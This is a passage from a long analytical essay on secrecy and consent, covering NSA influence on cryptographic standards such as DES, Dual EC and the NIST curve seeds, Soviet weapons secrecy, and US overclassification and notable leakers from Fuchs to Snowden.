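The NSA kept helping to write encryption standards after most export controls ended in 2000, and cryptographers repeatedly had to decide whether to trust a design that the agency hadn't fully explained. On the consent view, their trust should depend on how the agency behaves. But they might distrust it whatever it does, in which case behaving better would gain it little cooperation. Several disputes can help test this because the facts came out years later.

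### DES: right about the key, wrong about the tables

Critics of the Data Encryption Standard suspected the NSA of hiding a trapdoor in the cipher's substitution tables, the S-boxes, and of keeping its key too short. Coppersmith (1994), one of the cipher's designers at IBM, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM had built the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outside researchers didn't publish until about 1990.

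In this attack, the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The machine combines both messages with the same key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker must then predict how each S-box will change the difference. For any given input difference, an S-box has 32 pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would put two pairs on each output difference. An uneven spread makes prediction easier, and IBM allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs to share an output difference. A guess about one S-box is therefore correct at most a quarter of the time. If the S-boxes behave independently, guesses about ten of them are all correct at most once in about a million tries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack in public, estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion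 chosen messages.

IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974. Coppersmith writes that they kept it secret after talks with the NSA, because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the country's lead in cryptography. He was defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir's results support him. NIST also agrees that IBM's changes to the S-boxes strengthened the cipher.

The critics were right about the length of the DES key. The NSA tried to get IBM to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. An internal agency history, which the cr.yp.to blog quotes, says officials asked whether a public standard could resist everything short of a massive search and yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". Bernstein, who writes the blog, reads this as a decision to sabotage the standard. The passage records only a question from an internal debate,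 but together with the bargaining over the key it makes the agency's intentions fairly clear. In 1997 the NSA's deputy director was still testifying that law enforcement had no "brute force solution", meaning no practical way to try every key. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a DES key in a few days.

Anyone could check the complaint about the key with arithmetic, but the complaint about the S-boxes was a guess about what the designers were hiding. That suspicion was mistaken but still useful. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break the cipher or understand what the NSA had changed.

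The NSA's next public standard gave cryptographers another reason for suspicion. In 1991 NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm, a way to prove who sent a message, without mentioning that the NSA had designed it. A lawsuit by a group of computer professionals revealed the NSA's role. According to *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015), supporters of the rival RSA system claimed that the NSA had inserted a back door. RSA was patented and earned high licence fees, so some of these critics had money at stake as well as principles.

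### A random number generator with a trapdoor

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In the 2000s NIST worked with the NSA on a generator called Dual EC, which relied on two public constants, P and Q. To illustrate its trapdoor with ordinary numbers, suppose Q is 7, P is 35 and the generator's current secret number is 4. The generator outputs 4 × 7 = 28 and uses 4 × 35 = 140 to set its next secret number. Someone who knows that P is 5 times Q can multiply the output by 5, get 140 and predict all later outputs.

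If P and Q had been ordinary numbers, such as 35 and 7, anyone could have divided them to find the multiplier, 5. But they were points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy and nobody knows a practical way to undo it. Whoever picked the constants could have started with Q, multiplied it by a number of their choice to get P, and kept that number. The real generator also dropped 16 bits from each output, but an attacker could recover them by trying 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

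In 2007 the researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson announced that such a trapdoor was possible. Neither they nor anyone else could show that the NSA had kept the secret number. The security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. Most cryptographers didn't take the threat seriously, according to Bernstein. Shumow himself mocked "conspiracy theories" in a 2008 talk and called an attack "possible but improbable", partly because the NSA would be too likely to get caught.

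In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked agency documents to reporters. The New York Times wrote that the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. The documents also described a programme, with a budget of more than $250 million a year, to make commercial products easier to exploit, partly by influencing standards. By then, companies had paid for official certification of dozens of products that included Dual EC. The trapdoor also didn't stay under the NSA's control. The equipment maker Juniper used Dual EC with its own value of the constant Q, and an intruder changed the code to substitute another.

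In this case, cryptographers had trusted the NSA too much. Shumow had assumed that the agency cared more about its reputation than about gaining another way to read messages, a reasonable guess but apparently wrong. NIST later reviewed its standards process and concluded that the process had to be open and that cryptographers had to be able to trust it.

Distrust also affected the agency's other work. In 2017 The Japan Times carried a Reuters report about Simon and Speck, two ciphers that the NSA wanted as global industry standards. Experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries feared that the agency was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The NSA agreed to drop all but the most powerful versions. The report doesn't establish whether the fears were justified, but it shows that distrust led the agency to make concessions to experts from friendly countries, over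 whom it had no authority.

### Numbers that nobody could explain

The longest-running suspicion concerned a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Each curve has an equation with a few fixed numbers, and a bad choice of numbers can make the encryption easy to break. To show that nobody had rigged the curves, the standard derived one of those numbers by putting an arbitrary "seed" through a hash function, so that nobody could aim for a particular result. But someone who knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a trillion could keep trying seeds until a weak curve turned up.

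The NSA supplied the seeds for the curves "with no explanation or justification", in the words of Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). A designer with nothing to hide could have used the digits of π, as was done for another set of curves in 2005. The best available explanation was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. The security engineer Steve Weis asked NIST for its records, and his *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* quotes its 2019 reply that it had no relevant documents. Solinas died in early 2023, so by then the government might have been unable to explain the seeds even if it had wanted to.

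Dual EC made the missing explanation look worse. Bernstein and Lange (2016) describe in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* how the 2013 reports prompted extensive public discussion of whether NIST's other standards contained hidden weaknesses. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, thinks the Dual EC back door gave cryptographers a reason to suspect the curves.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found where the seeds came from. The NSA had generated them with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the solution in 2023, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, traces the most widely used curve, P-256, to a clock reading of 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997.

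The discovery limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. A billion tries would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the one-in-a-trillion weakness. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a method with 70 bits of freedom for planting a weakness, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda considers their method completely ruled out.

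The program produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's estimate of 30 bits already allows for this. A weakness common enough to turn up in a billion tries is still conceivable, but researchers haven't found one in more than 25 years.

Most specialists had never been very worried. Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for so long. Valsorda thinks theories of such a weakness appealed mainly to non-specialists, but says they still harmed confidence in sound encryption. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, agrees that such doubts gradually weaken trust. Bernstein, an expert, kept pressing the question, but he had also designed a competing curve. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's.

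### One layer of encryption or two

A newer dispute concerns protection against quantum computers, which could break elliptic-curve encryption if engineers can build large enough ones. Cryptographers have developed "post-quantum" methods, such as ML-KEM, that should resist them. Websites and browsers usually use a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve layer so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA wants products that can use ML-KEM alone. In June 2024 one of its officials wrote that the agency didn't expect to support hybrids in national security systems.

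A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, considered both options in 2025. The group adopted the hybrid proposal easily. According to a later post on the cr.yp.to blog, 20 people supported adopting the proposal for ML-KEM alone as a starting point, two supported it with conditions and seven, including Bernstein, opposed it.

The opponents' best evidence is the failure of SIKE, another post-quantum method. An experiment that began in 2019 used SIKE together with an elliptic-curve layer to protect tens of millions of connections. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022, and only the elliptic-curve layer kept the data safe from anyone who had recorded it. Bernstein argues that the second layer adds almost no overhead and that the NSA itself uses two independent layers for data it cares about. He also fears that purchasing managers will treat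 anything standardized as safe, as companies did with Dual EC.

Supporters want simpler software and a standard for customers who have already decided to use ML-KEM alone. A Cisco employee wrote that some of those customers had undoubted cryptographic expertise, and that Cisco would build what they were willing to buy. Bernstein suspects that this meant the NSA. If so, the agency's purchasing power explains some of the support, but probably not all of it, because the 20 supporters included Valsorda and engineers from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, as well as staff of the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ.

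By July 2026 the debate over whether to publish the standard was partly about the participants' employers. Rich Salz, who had opposed adopting the proposal in 2025, complained that Andrew Lee, a critic of the standard, gave opponents their academic titles but labelled supporters "NSA Employee". In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Lee (2026) conceded the point and posted a new list of supporters from Google, Cisco and Ericsson. Salz also argued that the task force's job was to tell people how to do what they wanted, not to choose only the best method, since security involves trade-offs such as message size and ease of deployment.

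The SIKE episode is a good reason to keep two layers whether or not the NSA has a hidden motive. Both sides can check it, as they can the arithmetic about the DES key. Nobody in the dispute has shown that the NSA can break ML-KEM, and being suspicious of the agency's supporters doesn't help anyone judge whether the second layer is worth keeping.

### What an explanation would have cost

Explaining the S-boxes in the 1970s would have given other countries a powerful method of attack. The NSA's silence drew suspicion, but it kept the method secret for about 16 years. Explaining the seeds in 1997 would have taken one sentence and revealed nothing useful to an enemy. If the NSA did plant the trapdoor in Dual EC, no truthful explanation could have made Dual EC acceptable.

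An agency that sometimes plants trapdoors also has a reason to stay silent about its honest work, because explaining harmless choices makes the unexplained ones more suspicious. In a hypothetical set of 100 standards, ten have trapdoors and are never explained. If the agency explains half of the 90 honest ones, 18% of the 55 left unexplained have trapdoors. If it explains 81 of them, more than half of the remaining 19 do. The NSA may just have been careless about the seeds, but outsiders could not tell whether it was careless or deliberately silent for this reason.

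Cryptographers' trust responded to the NSA's conduct, though slowly and sometimes wrongly. Many dismissed a sound warning in 2007, and after 2013 some suspected curves that were probably fine. The NSA can't easily restore trust with assurances, since it denied tampering with DES while knowing that it had bargained over the key length. Evidence that people could test without trusting the agency settled the doubts about the S-boxes and the seeds, and in both cases someone else supplied it. If the NSA had published its seed-generating program in 1997, any critic with a computer could have run the check that Valsorda ran 29 years later.

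## Whether secrecy can hold without consent: the Soviet case

American cryptographers who distrusted the NSA could publish anyway, go to court or find another employer. Soviet weapons scientists had none of these choices. The state employed nearly all of them, owned the publishers and decided who could travel abroad. If secrecy can hold anywhere without researchers' consent, it should have held in the Soviet Union.

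### How the Soviet system worked

In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison identifies four supports of Soviet secrecy. The state owned nearly everything, censors checked nearly everything before publication, Communist Party officials told each other only what they needed to know, and the secret police supervised a secrecy office in every workplace. By one estimate from the time, the censorship agency had at least 70,000 staff in the 1960s, while the Russian Empire had 46 censors in 1917. The central government issued 32,415 decrees from 1930 to 1941 and published only 3,990 of them, or about 12%.

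*The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes the rules that the workplace secrecy offices, which became known as first departments, followed from March 1948. The offices kept secret papers in locked rooms with barred windows and controlled who could read them. Employees filled in a questionnaire about their background and signed an oath of secrecy. Dedicated typists handled secret documents and couldn't leave papers in their desks overnight. The censors' list of forbidden topics had grown to 183 pages by 1987. The list was itself secret, so people who hadn't seen it often assumed that more information was secret than the rules required.

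Many weapons scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on public maps. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that these cities took their isolation and misleading language from the Gulag, the system of forced labour camps. The main weapons laboratory was at Sarov, a town whose name stayed secret for about forty years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*.

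Some engineers were prisoners who worked in *sharashkas*, prison design bureaus that developed weapons and industrial technology. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the authorities distrusted experts educated before the revolution but needed their experience, so they accused them of sabotage and put them to work in custody. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a wartime bomber in a sharashka.

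Even scientists who were free couldn't easily leave the country. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) recounts that by the late 1930s officials had made long trips abroad almost impossible and banned publication in foreign journals. Spies already faced the harshest punishments, and in 1947 Stalin added severe penalties for officials who carelessly disclosed a secret.

In the earlier inequality, a government could make up for the weapons physicist's missing sense of duty by raising the chance of getting caught from 5% to 9%. Censorship could work even better. If only one in ten attempts to publish the secret report reached readers, the expected gain would fall from 30 to 3, and the original threat of punishment would be enough to deter the physicist by itself.

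### Whether the scientists believed in the work

Andrei Sakharov, whose design became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, turned down the nuclear programme in 1946 and 1947. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he didn't want to leave basic research or his mentor, Igor Tamm. He joined in 1948, when the government brought in Tamm and several of his students. So scientists could sometimes refuse, at least early in their careers.

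Once inside the project, Sakharov had an "inner conviction that this work was necessary", as he wrote in a passage quoted by the Luxembourg Forum. He knew that the project took money from a poor, hungry country and used forced labour, but he hoped that hydrogen bombs would deter war. In the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, he recalls feeling that his work was crucial to a global balance of mutual deterrence. The Nation's *A Bombmaker of Conscience* adds that the young Sakharov thought everything Stalin did was for the best. His consent was probably sincere, but he gave it in a country where the government controlled most of what he could read about Stalin.

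Yuli Khariton was the scientific head of Sarov from 1946 until 1992. The historian David Holloway called him "essentially the Soviet Oppenheimer" in an interview with the Nuclear Museum. Khariton kept his position far longer than Oppenheimer did. He did not publicly confirm until after the Soviet Union collapsed that the first Soviet bomb had copied an American design.

Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the main history of the project, describes scientists who saw the bomb as a continuation of the war against Germany and thought their country needed one after Hiroshima. They were also afraid. Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief, ran the project. Holloway repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, that after the successful test in 1949 Beria gave the highest honours to the people he would have shot if it had failed.

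Lev Landau, a leading theoretical physicist who had spent a year in prison in the late 1930s, had much less faith in the state. A KGB report in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) uses informers and hidden microphones to describe his opinions up to December 1957. Landau called himself "an educated slave" and the Soviet system fascist. In 1952 he said that a reasonable person should stay as far as possible from practical nuclear work, but should be very careful about refusing it. In January 1953, during an antisemitic campaign, he told a friend that he did secret work only because he was Jewish and the work gave him some influence.

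Stalin died in March 1953. Two years later, Landau persuaded a minister to excuse him from secret projects. The timing supports the power view, since he withdrew when refusing had become less dangerous. The consent view predicts poor effort, which doesn't fit his work very well. Landau meant to do as little as he could, but the KGB acknowledged that he carried out specific tasks in good faith.

Landau was less careful about secrecy. In May 1957 he told Victor Weisskopf, the American physicist who had once helped Szilard, that he and Tamm had done calculations for atomic and hydrogen bombs. Informers may have exaggerated Landau's opinions, but the microphones picked up many of the same ones.

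### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited home in 1934 and Soviet officials refused to let him go back. By 1945 he was a celebrated physicist, ran the country's oxygen industry and sat on the committee in charge of the atomic bomb. That autumn he wrote two letters to Stalin asking to leave the project. He complained that Beria held the conductor's baton but couldn't read the score. Kapitsa wanted more trust between scientists and politicians, and proposed that administrators' orders require a scientist's signature.

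Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the bomb project without having the power to do the work his way. Kozhevnikov thinks he was asking for more control, though many people later believed that he had refused on moral grounds to build a bomb. Stalin released him from the committee that December. In August 1946, after a hostile review of his oxygen machines, the government also dismissed him from his institute. He spent the next several years doing small experiments at his country house.

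Kapitsa had asked for a say in decisions and respect from the people in charge, which is much of what the consent view recommends. He got neither, and the project succeeded without him less than four years after his letters. This is fairly strong evidence that a state can get good secret work from scientists without giving them much say. But Kapitsa was complaining about Beria's management, and nothing in his letters suggests that he wanted to publish about the bomb. The letters became widely known only in 1989.

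### The accident at Kyshtym

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals after its cooling failed. Contamination spread over thousands of square kilometres, and the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights. The disaster was named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city beside the plant was not on public maps.

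The public outside the region heard almost nothing for 19 years. In November 1976 the biologist Zhores Medvedev, then an exile in London, mentioned the explosion in an article for *New Scientist* about Soviet dissidents. He had heard about it from colleagues and assumed that Western experts already knew. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish.

Medvedev searched Soviet scientific journals for proof. Biologists had published studies of fish, plants and animals in radioactive areas, but censors had removed any explanation of where the radioactivity came from. The areas were much too large for deliberate experiments, and by comparing the species and dates he could work out roughly where and when the accident had happened.

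The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989, but files that the CIA released in 1977 showed that the agency had received reports of the disaster years before Medvedev's article. As with the hydrogen bomb in the United States, secrecy kept information from the public for longer than from the rival government.

### What secrecy cost

Soviet officials had to record every transfer of a secret document and keep those records secret too, which created more secret paperwork. In the archive of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, at least a third of the documents from 1954 to 1982 existed only to keep track of other secret documents. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, estimates that this burden was roughly ten times the comparable burden in the United States in 2010. He warns that one branch of the secret police may not be typical of the whole government.

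Soviet officials could spend months protecting documents that contained no real secrets. In 1954 an engineer at a rocket institute lost two copies of a report on a missile guidance test. A commission found nothing truly secret in the report, but the search spread to at least three other institutes because the report was stamped secret. The copies were never found. Decades later, the secrecy offices known as first departments sealed copying machines and printers over public holidays to stop people copying anti-Soviet material. At first they didn't seal the new desktop computers, because computers didn't use paper.

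These controls also held back technology. In the early 1950s the engineer Vladimir Fridkin designed a Soviet photocopier, and his colleagues used it to copy articles from foreign journals. The KGB had the machine dismantled and stopped its development.

Secrecy made it harder for anyone to check the defence industry. In the 1930s, weapons designers used it to keep away competitors and even potential buyers, and factory managers withheld cost figures that the military needed to agree a fair price. By the 1980s the government had hidden military spending so thoroughly that, in Harrison's view, even its leaders didn't know the total. Mikhail Gorbachev couldn't find it out when he wanted to decide how much to spend on defence.

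Duplicated research is a less certain drawback. Leaders of the bomb project sometimes gave similar tasks to two separate groups and compared the results. Kapitsa apparently considered this duplication a waste, and Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have wanted to keep the scientists dependent on him. But a second group can catch the first one's mistakes, and the Manhattan Project also pursued several methods at once.

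Physics suffered less than some other sciences. In 1948 the government forced biologists to abandon modern genetics, and physicists expected a similar attack at a conference planned for March 1949. The conference never took place, probably because Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the bomb project, intervened. According to the publisher's summary of Holloway's book at Blackwell's, the nuclear project saved Soviet physics as an island of intellectual autonomy. A physicist who resented the secret police could still have a good reason to support the secret work, because it protected the rest of the field.

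### Sakharov and Mirzayanov

In 1967 Sakharov asked the Soviet leadership for permission to publish an article on the dangers of missile defence, and they refused. The next year he wrote a long essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. Readers passed around typed copies, and *The New York Times* printed it in July 1968. The authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him from secret work that month, according to sakharov.space.

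The essay contained no weapons secrets, and Sakharov never revealed any. He wrote in his memoirs that he considered himself bound for life by the promise of secrecy he had freely made in 1948. The Harvard Crimson notes that he devoted a chapter to the "Third Idea", his crucial contribution to the hydrogen bomb, without revealing what it was. By then he had lost his clearance and his privileges and spent almost seven years in internal exile. He could still have faced worse punishment, but he explained his silence as a duty, one he continued to feel after he had stopped trusting the government.

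Vil Mirzayanov worked for more than two decades at the Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, where he headed the department that kept foreign spies from detecting its work. He lost his job after writing a critical article in 1991. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, revealed in *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a powerful new nerve agent while the government was negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The agent belonged to the family now known as Novichok, which the weapons programme had kept secret for about twenty years.

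The security service arrested Mirzayanov that October, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad. He had disclosed that the weapons existed but withheld their chemical formulas, which he published in a 2008 memoir after moving to the United States. His disclosure came less than a year after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a Moscow newspaper could finally print it. This suggests that censorship had done much to keep the programme secret.

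### How much coercion explains

Weapon designs are a poor test of whether coercion alone can keep a secret. Many Soviet designers wanted their country to match the United States, and even Sakharov in exile saw no good reason to publish a bomb design. Dissenters from the American bomb program, such as Szilard and Rotblat, took a similar view.

Kyshtym is a better test because thousands of evacuees knew about it, and they had never agreed to any secrecy rules and had good reason to complain. If each of 10,000 people had independently had a 0.1% chance a year of making the accident public, the secret would have had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting even one year. Coercion can't have silenced everyone, since Medvedev heard about the explosion from colleagues. But people who were willing to talk had no newspaper to print their story and few ways to reach anyone far away. In 1970 the average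 Soviet citizen made fewer than two long-distance calls, compared with 35 in the United States, and the KGB could listen in.

A democratic government can threaten scientists with prison, but it can't easily stop a rumour from reaching a reporter. It can still keep a smaller group quiet for a long time. In December 1949, the American plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of an experiment, and the public didn't learn about it until 1986. Unlike the Soviet authorities in the Urals, Hanford didn't evacuate anyone, so there were far fewer witnesses.

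## Overclassification and insiders who disclose secrets

American officials, like Soviet ones, have classified many harmless documents, but an American who thinks a secret is unjustified can take it to a newspaper. If secrecy depends on consent, overclassification should make people less willing to keep any secrets, including dangerous ones. Official reviews have warned about this since the 1950s. There is good evidence that needless secrecy makes people cynical about classification, but much less evidence that this cynicism leads them to disclose secrets.

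### How much the United States classifies

The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification across the federal government, counted 53,425 original classification decisions in fiscal year 2015, each making a piece of information secret for the first time. It also counted 52.8 million derivative decisions, nearly 1,000 for every original one, in which someone put already classified information into a new document and marked that document as classified too. In 2016 the government spent almost $17 billion protecting classified information.

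The count of 52.8 million decisions includes some secrets more than once. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an agency that claimed to have created hundreds of classified documents. Inspectors found that most of them were email replies and forwards.

The newest official figures give more information about the people who classify than about how much they classify. In fiscal year 2024, 1,661 officials had the authority to make original classification decisions. At one agency, four people held this authority and none had used it in nearly 15 years. The cost figures have become hard to interpret. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the Information Security Oversight Office can't tell whether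 spending changed that much or agencies counted it differently. Its inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they checked, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, so the error rate doesn't measure overclassification.

Officials' estimates of unnecessary secrecy are mostly very high. William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, thought in the early 1970s that the Defense Department had at least 20 million classified documents. According to Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), he believed that 99% of them didn't qualify under a strict reading of the rules. Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told Congress in 2004 that perhaps half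 of classified information didn't need to be classified. These officials knew the system well, but they were giving impressions and may have defined unnecessary secrecy differently.

The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of advisers to the Defense Department, had a nine-member task force on secrecy that included Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb. The members thought the department would benefit from cutting the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. They wanted to do this partly by letting secrecy expire sooner, so the 90% could include information that had needed protection when it was first classified.

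The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised the government not to count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one year. It thought secrecy worked best for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and did little good in basic research. It noted that America's lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown after the government decided in 1946 to release wartime research in those fields.

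The Defense Science Board also linked needless secrecy to leaks. It saw the number of leaks as a sign that Americans had limited respect for the secrecy rules, and wanted a system that people could respect and the government could enforce. Justice Potter Stewart made a similar argument in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. "When everything is classified, then nothing is classified," he wrote. He expected cynical or careless people to ignore such a system, and others to manipulate it to protect or promote themselves.

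In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation. Agencies tend to over-regulate in other areas too, but the public can't see how much they regulate through secrecy. The commission concluded that the government could protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets.

### Why officials stamp too much

The Defense Department's Committee on Classified Information (1956), made up of a civilian chairman and four retired senior officers, attributed overclassification to uneven penalties. A subordinate who released something sensitive could expect severe criticism, while hardly anyone got into trouble for protecting too much. Suppose an official with no wish to hide anything expects 50 times as much trouble for releasing a sensitive page as for classifying a harmless one. The official's safest policy is to classify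 every page with more than about a 2% chance of being sensitive.

Declassifying a document takes more work than classifying it. The Committee on Classified Information reported that an official who wanted to declassify a document had to consult the office that had classified it, then notify everyone with a copy. The Defense Department also tried to classify things it could not hide, such as the appearance of a new plane that the manufacturer had to roll out beside a public highway.

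Status and faster printing were other reasons for overclassification. A 1976 CIA study quoted in Unredacted found that some CIA offices deliberately published at the highest level of classification to make their reports seem more important. One office routinely added highly restricted material to its report so that a fast in-house press would print it the same day, instead of a day or so later at the ordinary printing shop.

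The results could be absurd. Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* lists some of Florence's examples. The Army had once classified a modern version of the bow and arrow, and the Navy had classified a report about sharks attacking sailors. The Air Force had classified pictures of transport planes with plush lounges for senior officers, apparently to avoid embarrassment.

Opinions differ on how common that motive is. The 1956 committee heard allegations that officials used classification to cover up mistakes but found no examples. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that classifiers mainly worried about embarrassment. The motive matters for the consent view because people may forgive excessive caution more easily than a cover-up.

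### What a stamp tells its reader

A clerk might find a report stamped secret that describes a danger to the public, and be unable to tell whether publishing it would help an enemy. Suppose the clerk values telling the public at 20 units, and thinks publication would do 100 units of harm if the report is harmful to release. If 90% of stamped material is harmful to release, the stamp is a strong warning. The expected harm is 90, so the clerk keeps quiet. If only 10% is harmful to release, the expected harm is 10, so the clerk calls a reporter.

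The clerk's second decision is reasonable, given that the stamp is weak evidence of danger. But if many clerks reason this way, about one in ten of their disclosures will do serious harm, because dangerous and harmless reports carry the same stamp.

People who can judge the contents don't have this problem. A bomb designer can see that a drawing is dangerous whatever is stamped on it, and can withhold it even while criticizing secrecy, as Herbert York did. Overclassification should therefore do the most damage among clerks, technicians and reporters, and the least among scientists handling secrets in their own field. But even scientists can misjudge the danger if compartmentalization keeps them from knowing how their work fits with someone else's.

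Overclassification can also weaken secrecy without changing anyone's opinion of it. The Committee on Classified Information thought the system was so overloaded that information that really needed protection was less safe, and it found that many people in the department had become casual about classified papers. Someone with 3,000 secret documents is more likely to leave one on a desk overnight than someone with three.

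The cynicism is well documented. In 1956 reporters' feelings about the classification stamp ranged from indifference to active contempt. The Committee on Classified Information compared the secrecy rules to Prohibition to show how hard it is to enforce rules that people don't consider necessary and reasonable. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a textbook for officials who classify nuclear information, says that needless secrecy about radioactive fallout from weapons tests was probably a major reason the Atomic Energy Commission lost credibility with the public.

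### Five people who disclosed secrets

The most famous insiders who disclosed secrets objected to things other than overclassification, so their cases don't support the idea that it drives people to disclose. They also differed from one another in how much they disclosed and whether they had first complained to anyone in authority.

| Insider | Main objection | Who received the information | What the insider held back | Internal route |
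| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klaus Fuchs | The Western powers were keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union | Soviet intelligence | Some information after the war, by his own account | None known |
| Theodore Hall | The United States might have a monopoly on the bomb | Soviet intelligence | Nothing known | None known |
| Daniel Ellsberg | The Vietnam War, and official deception about it | Members of Congress, then newspapers | Four volumes on diplomacy | Raised it with officials and senators |
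| Mordechai Vanunu | Israel's nuclear weapons, and their concealment | A British newspaper | Apparently little | None known |
| Edward Snowden | Mass surveillance that the government had approved in secret | Journalists | Left journalists to decide what to publish | Disputed |

Fuchs was a communist who began spying in Britain in 1941, before he went to Los Alamos. When he confessed in 1950, he said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and had believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other. Hall was 18 when he joined the laboratory and 19 when he approached Soviet agents in New York. Decades later, he said he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to if a depression followed the war. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him.

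Both men gave the information to one more government, which guarded it even more strictly than the Americans did, so they were not opposing secrecy itself. Niels Bohr could take his worries about secrecy to President Roosevelt in person, but nobody would have arranged such a meeting for Hall, who was 19. That doesn't excuse Hall, who isn't known to have raised his concerns with anyone in charge, but it suggests that internal channels are much less useful to junior employees.

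Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the Vietnam study, had a better case against its classification. Officials had classified all 7,000 pages as top secret, although the study was a history of decisions from 1945 to 1967. He began to photocopy it in 1969. He offered it to senators who opposed the war, and went to *The New York Times* only after they failed to make it public. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, notes that Ellsberg withheld four volumes of diplomatic material because he thought their release would do significant harm.

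Like the Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov, who revealed a weapons programme but at first withheld its formulas, Ellsberg decided for himself which secrets to disclose. He wrote much later that he had also copied papers on nuclear war planning and had meant to release them, but had lost them. He seems to have judged each set of papers by the good or harm he expected from publishing it, and he knew the subject well enough to do so. His main purpose was to end the war, so even if officials had classified only half of the study, he would still have had a reason to leak that half.

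Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, the secret centre of Israel's nuclear weapons programme. He smuggled in a camera, took about 60 photographs and gave them to *The Sunday Times*, which published the story in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. He objected both to the weapons and to Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that they existed, which kept Israelis from properly debating them. He was objecting to secrecy, but unlike a classified report about sharks, the secret he disclosed was one of the most important the country had.

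In 2013 Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor at the NSA, gave reporters files on the surveillance of ordinary people's communications. He said the public had a right to decide whether it wanted such programmes. Unlike Ellsberg, who had chosen which volumes to release, Snowden left most of the selection to others. He asked the journalists to publish only what was in the public interest, but he had given them far more than they needed for that purpose, and officials said that much of what he took concerned military matters.

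Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA said it could find only one relevant email, which asked about the ranking of legal authorities, and a House committee rejected his account. The official channels offered him little protection in any case. Pozen explains that the whistleblower laws never allow anyone to give classified information directly to the press. They also don't guarantee that a person who complains will keep their security clearance, and losing it usually means losing the job. Snowden also knew about Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained through official channels, later talked to a reporter and was prosecuted in 2010.

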